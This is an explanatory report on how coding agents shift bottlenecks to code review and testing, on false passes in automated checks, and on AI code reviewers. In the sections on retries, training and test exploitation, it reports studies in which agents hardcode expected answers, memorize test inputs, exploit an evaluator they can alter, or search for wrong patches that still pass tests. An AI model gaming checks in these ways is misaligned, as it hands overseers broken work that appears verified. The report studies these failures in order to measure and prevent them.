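In the November version of their paper, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents, and the estimate was slightly below zero. If reviewers had been overwhelmed, more faults would probably have reached customers. Two days before summarizing the paper, Woodruff had published an essay claiming that most teams with agents end up rubber-stamping code and shipping software that breaks more often. Woodruff withdrew both claims because of the new data.

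Woodruff now thinks reviews are slow because reviewers are receiving more code, and worse code, and sending the bad parts back, so customers notice no difference. The extra comments and the modest growth in finished work fit this explanation. But bug reports would also have stayed level if the agents' code had been as sound as people's and the reviewers had merely been cautious.

Bug reports are also an imperfect measure of faults. Someone has to notice a fault and file a report, and a security hole of the kind that agents left in SusVibes could go unnoticed for years. A single report may concern a misspelled button or a day-long outage, and Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on outages. Firms that pay to have their engineering analyzed are also probably more disciplined than most.

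At least one company responded to the load very differently. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized firm whose management ordered it to double its output with AI. The amount of code to review grew along with output, and AI reviewers largely replaced the human ones. Many firms like this can go unnoticed in an average over hundreds.

### What reviewers at Microsoft report

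Activity records show that reviews got longer but give little indication of why. To find out, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers, most of them with unusually heavy review loads, for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. The study evidently took place at Microsoft, where three of the four authors work. The survey ran from July 29 to August 21, 2026, and drew 2,590 usable responses. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review.

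More than three times as many respondents agreed as disagreed that they had trouble keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews. When those who remembered the time before AI-assisted coding compared it with the present, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Other comparisons suggest why:

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
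| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Authors' descriptions of their changes have improved, perhaps because agents write them, but authors are less able to answer questions about those changes. One interviewee said of rushed authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Another complained that managers assume AI can do a job in 40 minutes and leave no time for anyone to review the result.

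Large changes are a problem at Google too. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes working for days with AI on a feature that became one enormous pull request. Boonstra's team found that its bottleneck had moved from writing software to reviewing and integrating it.

One possible remedy is to have AI review the code too. Of all the respondents to the Microsoft survey, 82% had used AI for review themselves, and 93% had seen an AI reviewer's comments on changes they were reviewing. Among those who had used it, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people used or encountered AI review, and none was linked to less difficulty in keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than people who didn't.

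This doesn't show that AI reviewers are useless. People with the longest queues have the most reason to try them, and several interviewees had done so because they were overwhelmed. Nearly everyone had also been exposed to the tools, which left few people for comparison. But a firm can't assume that adding an AI reviewer will clear its queue. In Chen and Stratton's November version, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

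Respondents thought more highly of improving a change before it reaches the reviewer than of adding people or hours to review. A rule that authors must check their own work before submitting it, by hand or with AI, had been used or seen by 41%, and 27% put it among the two most helpful measures they knew. For adding people or hours, the figures were 31% and 11%. This is another hint that the quality of the drafts is a large part of the problem, although it rests on respondents' opinions of what helped, which nobody tested by measurement.

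The response rate was 9%, and people who are fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also made the comparisons from memory. Despite these limits, the answers add to Chen and Stratton's finding that firms as a whole spent more time on review and wrote more comments. Many individual reviewers at Microsoft felt they were reading less thoroughly than they should.

### When the checks are the slowest step

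In its inner loop, an agent waits for tests rather than reviewers, because no one has to approve each attempt. If each attempt takes 5 minutes to write, the agent can make about 205 attempts in 24 hours with a 2-minute test suite, but only about 8 with a 3-hour suite.

A faster agent makes little difference in the second case. If the agent wrote each attempt in 30 seconds, it could make 576 attempts a day with the short suite but still 8 with the long one. Amdahl's law applies here too, since writing takes less than 3% of each three-hour cycle.

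The team could run attempts in parallel. To make 205 attempts a day with the 3-hour suite, it would need about 26 test environments running around the clock, or more than 600 machine-hours a day instead of 7. It would also lose some of the benefit of testing, because an agent can't use the failure of one attempt to improve others that started at the same time. All 26 may contain a mistake that the first result would have revealed.

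Flaky tests, which sometimes fail on correct code, make a slow suite slower. If a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, the whole suite passes on correct code only 37% of the time. A team that insists on a clean run then needs 2.7 runs on average, so a 3-hour suite takes about 8 hours.

Most teams would rerun only the failed tests, which is much quicker but produces more false passes. Some real faults appear only occasionally, such as when two customers use the same discount code at once. If such a fault makes a test fail half the time, and the team accepts a pass on any of three tries, the faulty change gets through 87.5% of the time.

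Builds and tests already seem to be holding some teams back. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slows the team down anymore, but that verification, review and security do. Fung singled out CI. A developer in the Microsoft study could produce five pull requests a day but then had to deal with review comments, restart builds and watch each one until it merged.

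O'Reilly also cites data on 28 million runs of CircleCI, a commercial CI service. The data show a lot of activity on branches, the separate copies where people and agents develop changes, while the number of changes reaching the main version stayed flat or fell. This pattern would appear whether CI, review or a product decision was holding up the changes, so it is better evidence that a bottleneck exists than of where it is.

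### Long experiments and low success rates

Some checks are slow because of what they measure. If an agent changes how an AI model learns, the team may have to train a model to find out whether the change helped. If each training run takes three days, the team can test about 120 ideas a year one after another, however quickly the agent writes them. More computers allow more runs at once, and trial runs on small models can weed out bad ideas if small models respond to changes the same way large ones do.

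OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives an idea of how much checking such work needs. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks without help in October, double the 23% they finished in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

If attempts succeeded independently at these rates, the checks would have to examine about 1.3 attempts per success at monitoring and 4 per success at writing the serving code. In practice, an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again, and a person may be able to salvage a partial result. Still, the lower the success rate, the more work it takes to tell the successes from the failures. Better monitoring can save computing time by stopping hopeless runs early, but a promising run still has to finish.

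Each extra attempt also costs money. OpenAI put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices. At that level of spending, a team may run out of budget before it runs out of capacity to review or test the code.

Google DeepMind's figures suggest that people are still involved before review. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute. The laboratory saw no significant speedup in its AI progress. "Steering" could mean one short instruction or hours of corrections, so the figure doesn't show how much time people spent. But even without a final review, most changes would still need someone's attention earlier on.

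### Waiting for a decision

Missing specifications can be the bottleneck even when the tests are fast and the reviewers have time. For example, the shop's agent may need to know whether "SPRING10" and "spring10" should count as the same discount code, which more computing power can't settle. The agent could write and test both versions in ten minutes, but if the manager takes a day to answer, the task still takes a day.

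Managers seem to recognize the problem. For *On to the Next Bottleneck*, the venture capital firm Madrona asked product and engineering leaders where their bottlenecks had moved. 57% named the time that changes wait for review, and 49% named unclear specifications or requirements. Their answers were mostly impressions, as 63% relied mainly on anecdotes and team sentiment to judge AI's effect.

Delays caused by unclear specifications can also look like a shortage of reviewers. In the Microsoft study, 44% of respondents agreed that authors now discuss the design with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. Some teams skip the discussion because an agent can build a prototype faster than people can agree on a plan. The reviewer then has to judge the design and the code together, and 56% of respondents said they now put more effort into checking whether a change addresses the right problem.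 All of this time would be recorded as review, although much of it went into a design decision that nobody had made earlier.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* proposes writing more detailed specifications to reduce the amount of generated code and the number of defects in it. That would relieve reviewers, but writing a good specification takes time from people who know the system, who are often the same people who review the changes.

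### Finding the slowest step

A team can often find its bottleneck from the timestamps its tools already record. A bottleneck shows up as a growing pile of work in front of one step while the people or machines after it have time to spare. A slow step without a growing pile delays each change but doesn't limit how many get through. For example, a 3-hour test suite isn't a bottleneck if it runs once on each finished change, overnight, on machines with spare capacity, but it becomes one if an agent has to wait for it after every attempt.

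| What the team sees | Probable limit | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Changes pass CI quickly, then wait days for a first comment | Reviewers' time | More people who know the code, and fewer or smaller changes |
| Reviewers start promptly but send most changes back | Quality of the drafts | Checks that a change must pass before a person reads it |
| Agents mostly wait for results, and reviewers have time to spare | The tests | Faster tests, more machines, repairs to flaky tests |
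| Comments are mostly about what the change should do | The specification | An earlier decision by whoever owns the requirement |
| Approved changes pile up before release | The release process | More frequent releases |

The team can test its diagnosis by adding capacity to one step for two weeks, perhaps by having two programmers do nothing but review. If the team then completes more tasks, review was the limit. If approved changes pile up at another step instead, that step is also a limit. Completed tasks are a better measure than merged changes, because agents can split one task into five pull requests.

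Removing a bottleneck raises output only to the limit set by the next one. If the shop stopped reviewing changes, its limit would rise from 10 a day to the 14 that its CI machines can test, even though its agents can write 30. If its reviewers had been right to reject one change in five, almost three of those 14 would be faulty.

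## What happens to the feedback signal when people leave the loop

Faulty changes that nobody stops damage the software. They can also distort later work, because agents, teams and AI developers all use verdicts on code to decide what to do next.

### Three uses of a verdict

When an agent uses a verdict to decide what to try next, a detailed failure message is more useful than a bare rejection because it explains what went wrong. A wrong verdict at this stage affects only the current change, and a later check can still catch the mistake.

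A team can also use verdicts to choose among attempts. For example, it can have an agent write twenty versions of the refund function and keep the first one that passes. The explanation hardly matters then, but the team needs a check that passes correct versions much more often than incorrect ones.

Finally, an AI developer can use verdicts to train a model. The model attempts many tasks, a check scores each attempt, and the training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from a program such as a test suite, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If a check wrongly passes an attempt during training, the model may later repeat the mistake in unrelated programs.

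Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic and scored 256 attempts at every training step, or 12,800 verdicts in the first 50 steps. A person spending five minutes on each would need more than 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Developers who train models this way have to automate most of the verdicts.

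### How the two kinds of verdict differ

| | A person reads the change | A machine runs the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to days, including the wait | Seconds to hours |
| Cost | Similar for every change | High for writing the tests, low for each run |
| Noise | Two reviewers may disagree, and one may be inconsistent | The same verdict every time, except for flaky tests |
| Coverage | Anything the reader notices, including a missing requirement | Only the comparisons that somebody wrote |
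| What can game it | Work that looks right | Work that satisfies the comparisons without doing the job |

Human reviewers' judgments can vary considerably. METR's maintainers, for example, accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had merged years earlier. Tests are more consistent, but a faulty test repeats the same error every time.

An agent can learn to exploit a constant gap in an automated check, but not a reviewer's occasional lapse of attention, because nothing in the code causes the lapse. Reviewers also make some mistakes consistently, such as trusting any function with a sensible name, and an agent could learn to exploit those too.

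### How much of the accepted work is right

Let p be the share of attempts that are right, t the chance that a right attempt passes, and f the chance that a wrong one passes. Then pt of all attempts are right and pass, while (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The share of accepted work that is right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the tests pass 95% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of 10,000 attempts are correct, the tests pass 2,850 correct attempts and 700 wrong ones, so 80% of the accepted work is correct. On harder tasks, where only 5% of attempts are correct, the tests pass 475 correct attempts and 950 wrong ones, so the share falls to 33%. The tests' error rates are the same in both cases, but more of the attempts on harder tasks are wrong.

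Under this formula, a pass multiplies the odds that an attempt is right by t/f, which is 9.5 here. Eliminating false rejections would raise this factor only to 10, while halving the false pass rate would double it to 19. A team that wants to trust its accepted work should therefore focus on reducing false passes.

The odds also determine how much harm a wrong change can do before merging everything that passes stops being worthwhile. If only a third of the merged changes are right, a wrong change must do less than half as much harm as a right one does good. If 80% are right, it can do up to about four times as much.

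A human reviewer who also checks the work might pass 95% of right attempts and 40% of wrong ones. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the tests' mistakes, 90.25% of right attempts and 4% of wrong ones pass both.

| Share of accepted work that is right | 30% of attempts right | 5% of attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 80% | 33% |
| Tests and an independent reviewer | 91% | 54% |
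| Tests and a reviewer who misses the same faults | 79% | 32% |

This reviewer misses two in five faulty changes, but removing the reviewer would still raise the share of merged changes that are faulty from 9% to 20% on the easier tasks and from 46% to 67% on the harder ones.

In the last row, the reviewer also rejects 60% of all wrong attempts, but the tests have already rejected every one of those. The reviewer therefore only rejects some additional sound work, so the accepted work gets slightly worse.

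Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. Basili and Selby found that reading and testing uncover different kinds of fault, which suggests that people can add a lot. They probably add less if they start from a passing test run and look only at what the tests cover. Adding more automated judges may not help much either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automated checks, cites one in which nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes.

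### Retries

On a task that an agent cannot solve, every pass is a false pass. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The agent would then most likely report that it had finished the task, although none of its attempts solved it.

Retries also do harm when only some of the tasks are unsolvable. Suppose a team has 100 tasks. On half of them, 80% of the agent's attempts are correct, and on the other half it never succeeds. After one attempt at each task, about 44 pass the tests, 38 of them with correct solutions. If the agent may make up to 20 attempts at each task, about 94 pass, but only 49 of those have correct solutions, so the retries add 11 correct solutions and 39 wrong ones.

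In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same pattern in the models of that time. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. They checked the solutions with the benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to see which of the passing solutions were right. False passes became more common as the number of attempts rose, because the models solved the easy problems early and only the hard ones remained.

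Weaker models' passing solutions were also wrong more often, as the formula predicts for a lower p. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. Those models are long out of date, but the same problem arises with better models on tasks that are hard for them.

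The 88% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If an agent keeps making the same mistake and the tests keep catching it, retrying does no harm. But an agent that reads the test output can tailor its next attempt to the tests that failed. In an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, an AI system deliberately looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified tasks. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks on the first attempt and for 28.5% when it could keep trying.

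### Random errors in training

A check can be too unreliable for choosing what to merge and still be useful for training. In the most common method, a model attempts the same task several times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. As long as the check gives right attempts higher scores on average than wrong ones, right attempts tend to be above the group's average, and the model improves.

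Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how fast p changes under this method in a simplified model:

rate of change of p = η × (t − f)/σ × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If t is greater than f, errors slow the improvement. If the two are equal, the model learns nothing, and if f is greater, it gets worse. The rate is also zero when p is zero, so a model that never gets a task right can't learn it from verdicts alone, however accurate they are.

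With the tests from the earlier example, two thirds of the accepted work on hard tasks is wrong. But t − f is 0.85, close to the value of 1 for a perfect check, so training on the tests' verdicts should still work well.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small model to write Python with artificial errors in the verdicts, and found the predicted turning point where t equals f. Above that point, the errors still lowered the model's score. Gupta and Joshi report that when t − f was 0.3, the model scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors.

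*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found even more tolerance for errors. The researchers trained a model on 374 short Python problems, grouped its attempts by problem, and reversed all the test results in randomly chosen groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the score without errors, and at 30% it was about two points lower. The true losses could be somewhat larger, since the margin of error at 20% allows a loss of 2.9 points. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

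This tolerance doesn't extend to every model. In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a Qwen model got 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the verdicts on 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 76% after normal training. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

Real checks make systematic errors, but Plesner and colleagues drew new ones at random every time the model returned to a problem, so it had no lasting error to exploit. They also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted, without running the code, whether each test would pass. The model's best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a large judge and 0.704 with a small one. They ran the experiment only once with each judge and did not determine which of the small judge's errors caused the lower score.

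*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) seems to contradict this result. In that study, AI judges picked training examples without running them, and the resulting model did about as well as one trained on examples picked by a structured test suite. The judges may even have kept good solutions that strict tests would have discarded. Perhaps the results differ because these judges picked from a fixed set of solutions, so the model could not adapt to the judges' weaknesses.

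### Why the false pass rate rises

The false pass rate depends on the agent as well as the tests, because it is an average over the agent's wrong attempts. If 2% of those attempts have a fault that the tests never catch, such as allowing refunds on day 31, and the rest each have an 8% chance of passing, the false pass rate is about 10%.

Suppose that after each round of training, the model produces right attempts, hidden faults and other faults in the same proportions as among the attempts that passed in the previous round. Right attempts still pass 95% of the time.

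| | Right attempts | False pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% |
| After round 1 | 81% | 27% |
| After round 2 | 94% | 78% |
| After round 3 | 95% | 98% |

The model has become much better, but the tests haven't changed. They can't detect almost all of the faults the model still produces, so most of their rejections are now false alarms.

The outcome is worse on hard tasks. If only 5% of attempts are correct at the start, after three rounds 69% are correct and 30% have the hidden fault. Further training increases the share with the hidden fault, because those attempts always pass, while correct ones fail 5% of the time. A team that repeatedly keeps the agents that pass the most tests and makes new versions of them gets the same effect without any training.

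Egashira and colleagues observed this process in training. Their models learned to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and the researchers deliberately built errors into the program that checked the answers. When the program accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, the false pass rate rose to nearly 100% by about training step 50. Almost every attempt then got the same score, and the model stopped improving.

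In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and invent the result. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker.

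The damage was hard to predict from the checker's initial accuracy, since a collapse could start from a very low false pass rate. Consistent false rejections did much less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did nearly as well as a model trained with accurate verdicts.

These results came from experiments with small models, simple sums and planted errors. Ordinary gaps in tests can be harmless. In another study covered by Gupta and Joshi, a model trained on Python problems with incomplete tests. The gaps inflated its training score by more than eight points but barely changed its accuracy under better tests, and false passes did not become more common over 800 training steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error does most harm when the model can find it and reproduce it at will. But this conclusion rests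 on a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models were large.

Judges can also become less reliable even when nobody trains a model against them. One study in the survey tested an AI judge that had no reference answer. As the models it judged became stronger, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 32% to 83%, presumably because better models make mistakes that are harder to recognize.

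### How often agents exploit tests

The simplest way to game a test is to write its expected answer into the program. *EvilGenie* (2025) measured how often three commercial coding agents did this. They did it on 0%, 0.7% and 2.1% of 145 problems with fair tests. On nine problems whose tests rejected some reasonable solutions, they did it on two, three and four problems (22%, 33% and 44%).

Nine problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large. If the tests reject a sound solution, the agent may be able to pass only by fitting its program to the tests. The overly strict tests that OpenAI found in its benchmark audits could therefore cause false passes as well as false rejections.

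In a benchmark covered by Gupta and Joshi, 13 leading models attempted tasks that involved using tools, and the share of cases with exploits ranged from 0% to 22.3% depending on the model. Making the automatic graders harder to exploit cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

On large projects, visible tests may miss much more. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests for each feature, but hidden tests checked that several features worked together, as the task description required. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, and a hidden test would use both in one query.

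Every model's code passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates was up to 21 points on programs of under 10,000 lines and up to 100 points on programs of over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and letting the agents search for longer did not reliably close them.

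Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Some of the gap clearly is reward hacking, since one agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. But an agent can also produce a gap without cheating, by building two features that fail to work together. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how much incorrect code passes visible tests than of how often agents cheat.

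Gaming can do much more damage during training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model that could alter its own evaluator ended up exploiting it in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

Test gaming can also pass from one model to another. In another experiment, six models first learned from a different model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained gaming. Within 100 steps of further training, two of the six had begun to game the tests, and their real performance collapsed. The other four gamed the tests little or not at all. A developer who reuses a model's accepted work as training data may need to check it for gaming, even if gaming is rare.

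### Security over repeated revisions

The most cited experiment on loops without people is reported in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025). It began with ten short C and Java programs that tools and experts had found free of security flaws. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction: make it faster, add features, make it more secure, or simply improve it. This produced 400 versions, with nobody correcting the code between rounds.

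Versions from the first rounds averaged 2.1 security flaws, those from rounds three to seven averaged 4.7, and those from rounds eight to ten averaged 6.2. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct flaws, compared with 38 for requests for better security. Even so, the programs in the security group ended up less secure than they started.

The rise from 2.1 to 6.2 is a more reliable figure to cite than the paper's best-known one, a 37.6% increase in critical flaws after five rounds. The 37.6% appears in the abstract, but the results section doesn't show how it was calculated. Since the original programs had no known flaws, the increase must be relative to some later version, and the paper doesn't identify which.

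The experiment shows that a model can make code less secure when nothing in the loop checks security. It had no comparison group with human review, so it doesn't show how much people would have helped. Shukla and colleagues recommend a human review after at most three AI revisions, but they didn't test this rule. The model also had no test results, which a coding agent normally has.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 24 small Python and Java programs. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, a static analysis tool found more flaws than at the start in 43.7% of the revision sequences. They then tried several automatic gates with a newer model, GPT-5-Nano. An AI reviewer looked for security problems that the static analysis tool could miss, such as a deleted check on user input.

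| Gate between revisions | Sequences with more hidden problems | Lines added or deleted in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Static analysis | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Tests | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Static analysis and tests | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full system, which also protects security-critical code | 2.1% | 58,216 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that static analysis made things worse because clean scans led the model to make larger rewrites. Their data don't support this: with static analysis, the model changed about as much code as it did with no gate, and it changed much less with the test gate. The differences may also be due to chance. If each row covers 96 sequences, as each model does in the paper's other experiments, the first three rows correspond to 12, 20 and 22 sequences. The safer conclusion is that neither gate reduced the hidden problems on its own.

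The full system, shown in the last row, identified code that protected the program, such as checks on passwords or user input, and rejected revisions that removed it. Hidden problems increased in only about 2% of the sequences, even though no person took part, but the system completed only 77% of the revisions. Judging by an AI reviewer's count of the problems, adding the missing security requirement to the automatic check seems to have achieved much of what a careful reviewer would have done.

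### A loop that improves its own reviewer

A fixed check gets easier to pass as agents adapt to it, so a natural response is to improve the check too. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues built a system that does this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (June 2026, later revised). It keeps multiple versions of a coding agent. An AI system edits one version's instructions and tools to make a new version, which then attempts tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. The benchmark's tests score its patches, and an AI reviewer that can't see the tests gives a second score.

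At set points in the search, a new reviewer can replace the current one if it does better on patches whose correct verdicts are known. The final coding agent passed 82.1% of tasks that the search had not used, while an agent from a similar search without the evolving reviewer passed 75.0%.

Six of the seven reviewers for which the paper gives figures were nearly useless as filters, accepting between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests and a similar share of those that passed. Only the seventh, which scored best, could tell them apart, accepting 35.0% of passing patches and 20.8% of failing ones. About 83% of the patches it approved passed the tests, compared with about 75% of all the patches it judged. This modest improvement meant rejecting almost two thirds of the passing patches, although some of those may have had faults that the tests missed.

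Good reviewing probably did not produce the better coding agent. The search found that agent after only three changes of reviewer, when the current reviewer still approved nearly everything. The benefit may have come from improvements to code that the coder and the reviewer shared. The advantage is also small, probably two test tasks out of 28, since the pass rates reported for these two agents are all multiples of 1/28.

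The researchers' experiments on writing research papers show the danger of a fixed check more clearly. In a run with the same AI reviewer throughout, the AI writer improved until the reviewer accepted all 75 papers used to validate the writer. That reviewer agreed with the known decisions on other papers only 78% of the time. The perfect acceptance rate therefore mainly showed that the writer had learned to satisfy this reviewer.

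This system still relied partly on people. Human reviewers had made the known decisions on papers, and without those outside verdicts Iacob and colleagues would have had no good way to tell whether a new reviewer was better or just different.

### When removing people improves the signal

A human verdict can also be a poor signal to learn from. In Qi and colleagues' data on fixes meant to make code faster, most rejections came without a reason and some merges took only minutes, so an agent could not have learned much from either. A program that timed the code would have given an agent faster and more accurate feedback.

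People also have blind spots that an agent could learn to exploit. Singh and colleagues found that reviewers accept more incorrect code when it is complex. Training a model on human approvals would make the faults that reviewers tend to overlook more common, as happened with the tests and the refund on day 31. Shukla and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's code generally looked more sophisticated with each revision while its flaws multiplied. They suspect that this apparent sophistication would lead developers to trust the code, but no developers judged it in their experiment.

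The formula shows when a reviewer is worth keeping. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, who passes 95% of correct work and 40% of incorrect work, checks 10,000 attempts, of which 30% are correct.

| False pass rate of the tests | Wrong changes the reviewer stops | Right changes the reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 420 | about 143 |
| 0.1% | about 4 | about 143 |

The reviewer stops about three wrong changes for every right one rejected with the weaker tests, but rejects about 34 right changes for every wrong one stopped with the stronger tests. If the changes affect only the wording of a web page, the team would do better without this reviewer. If a wrong change could expose customers' card numbers, stopping four of them may be worth 143 unnecessary rejections, especially since the agent can revise and resubmit the rejected work.

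Removing people from the loop improves the feedback signal when the automated check covers nearly everything that matters and the agent can't easily exploit what the check leaves out. A proof checker comes close to meeting both conditions if the specification is right, and a speed measurement can too if the data are realistic, but tests that an agent wrote for its own code usually don't.

A team can find out whether it is in this position by having someone thoroughly examine a random sample of accepted changes. It can't tell from its pass rate, because false passes raise that too. If all the changes in a sample of 100 are sound, the share of faulty changes among those accepted is probably below about 3%. The team would need to repeat this as its agents change, since the false pass rate changes with them.

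Occasional outside checks during training can prevent some of the damage. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Egashira and colleagues used accurate verdicts at every tenth step, models that would otherwise have stopped improving were only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they needed accurate verdicts at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the word that had triggered the false passes. With 256 attempts per step, checking every second step would be far more work than people could do by hand.

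## AI reviewers and sorting changes by risk

People can't examine thousands of changes a day, but a language model can at least read them all. Many firms now have an AI reviewer comment on changes before a person sees them, and some let it help approve the least risky ones without human review.

### How an AI reviewer works

When someone opens a pull request, the AI reviewer gives a language model the changed lines, the description and the team's review instructions. The simplest reviewers generate comments from that alone. Others are agents that search the code base and open the functions that call the changed code before commenting.

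*The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes the AI reviewer that OpenHands, a maker of coding agents, uses on its own code. The reviewer follows a checklist of ten scenarios that gives priority to poor data structures, security and correctness problems, missing tests, and risky outside software. It then rates the change as low, medium or high risk, gives a verdict, and flags high-risk changes for a human.

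This reviewer only reads the code. OpenHands has a separate agent that builds the program, starts it and tries the changed feature as a user would. A model that reads the shop's refund function can detect the line that logs card numbers, which the shop's tests miss. But it can only predict what the function returns on day 30, while running a test shows the actual result.

An AI reviewer also lacks some of the context a human colleague has. If a manager explained in a meeting what "within 30 days" meant and nobody wrote it down, the model has no access to that explanation. An AI reviewer's main advantage is speed. A review often takes a few minutes, so a team can make it part of the agent's inner loop and repeat it after every revision.

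Teams can give the OpenHands reviewer a file with their own guidelines. The reviewer reads this file from the branch under review, so new guidelines take effect immediately, but a change can also include edits to the instructions for its own review. A team that lets an AI reviewer approve changes would be safer if the reviewer read the guidelines from the main branch.

### How many known faults they find

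In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on known bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They traced the bugs to the pull requests that introduced them and kept 174 bugs that came from a single pull request and that a language model judged detectable from the code. They then had AI reviewers examine those pull requests.

The best reviewers, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the bugs when they criticized and revised their own reviews before submitting them. Both found almost half of the most serious bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of all bugs, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that chose a reviewer by how helpful its comments seemed could therefore end up with one that finds few bugs.

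Those models are well behind the current ones. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested newer models on 265 security flaws in nine widely used projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. For most of the flaws, they ran an attack to confirm that the flaw was absent before the change that introduced it, present afterward and gone after the later repair. The reviewers received the change, its commit message and the code base. To get credit, they had to explain the cause of the flaw, not just point to the right lines.

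| Model | Flaws found | Average time per change |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 12.6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 3.3 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 20.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 1.4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 5.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 2.7 minutes |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 2.7 minutes |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 11.5 minutes |

The differences among the top four could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, but it doesn't seem to have favored its own much. Its score rose by only one flaw when the researchers switched to it from another judge.

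The projects had merged all of these faulty changes, like those in *CR-Bench-v2*, so any person who reviewed them missed the fault. A model that finds three quarters of such faults could clearly add to human review. But neither test shows that models review better than people, because both leave out the faults that people caught before merging.

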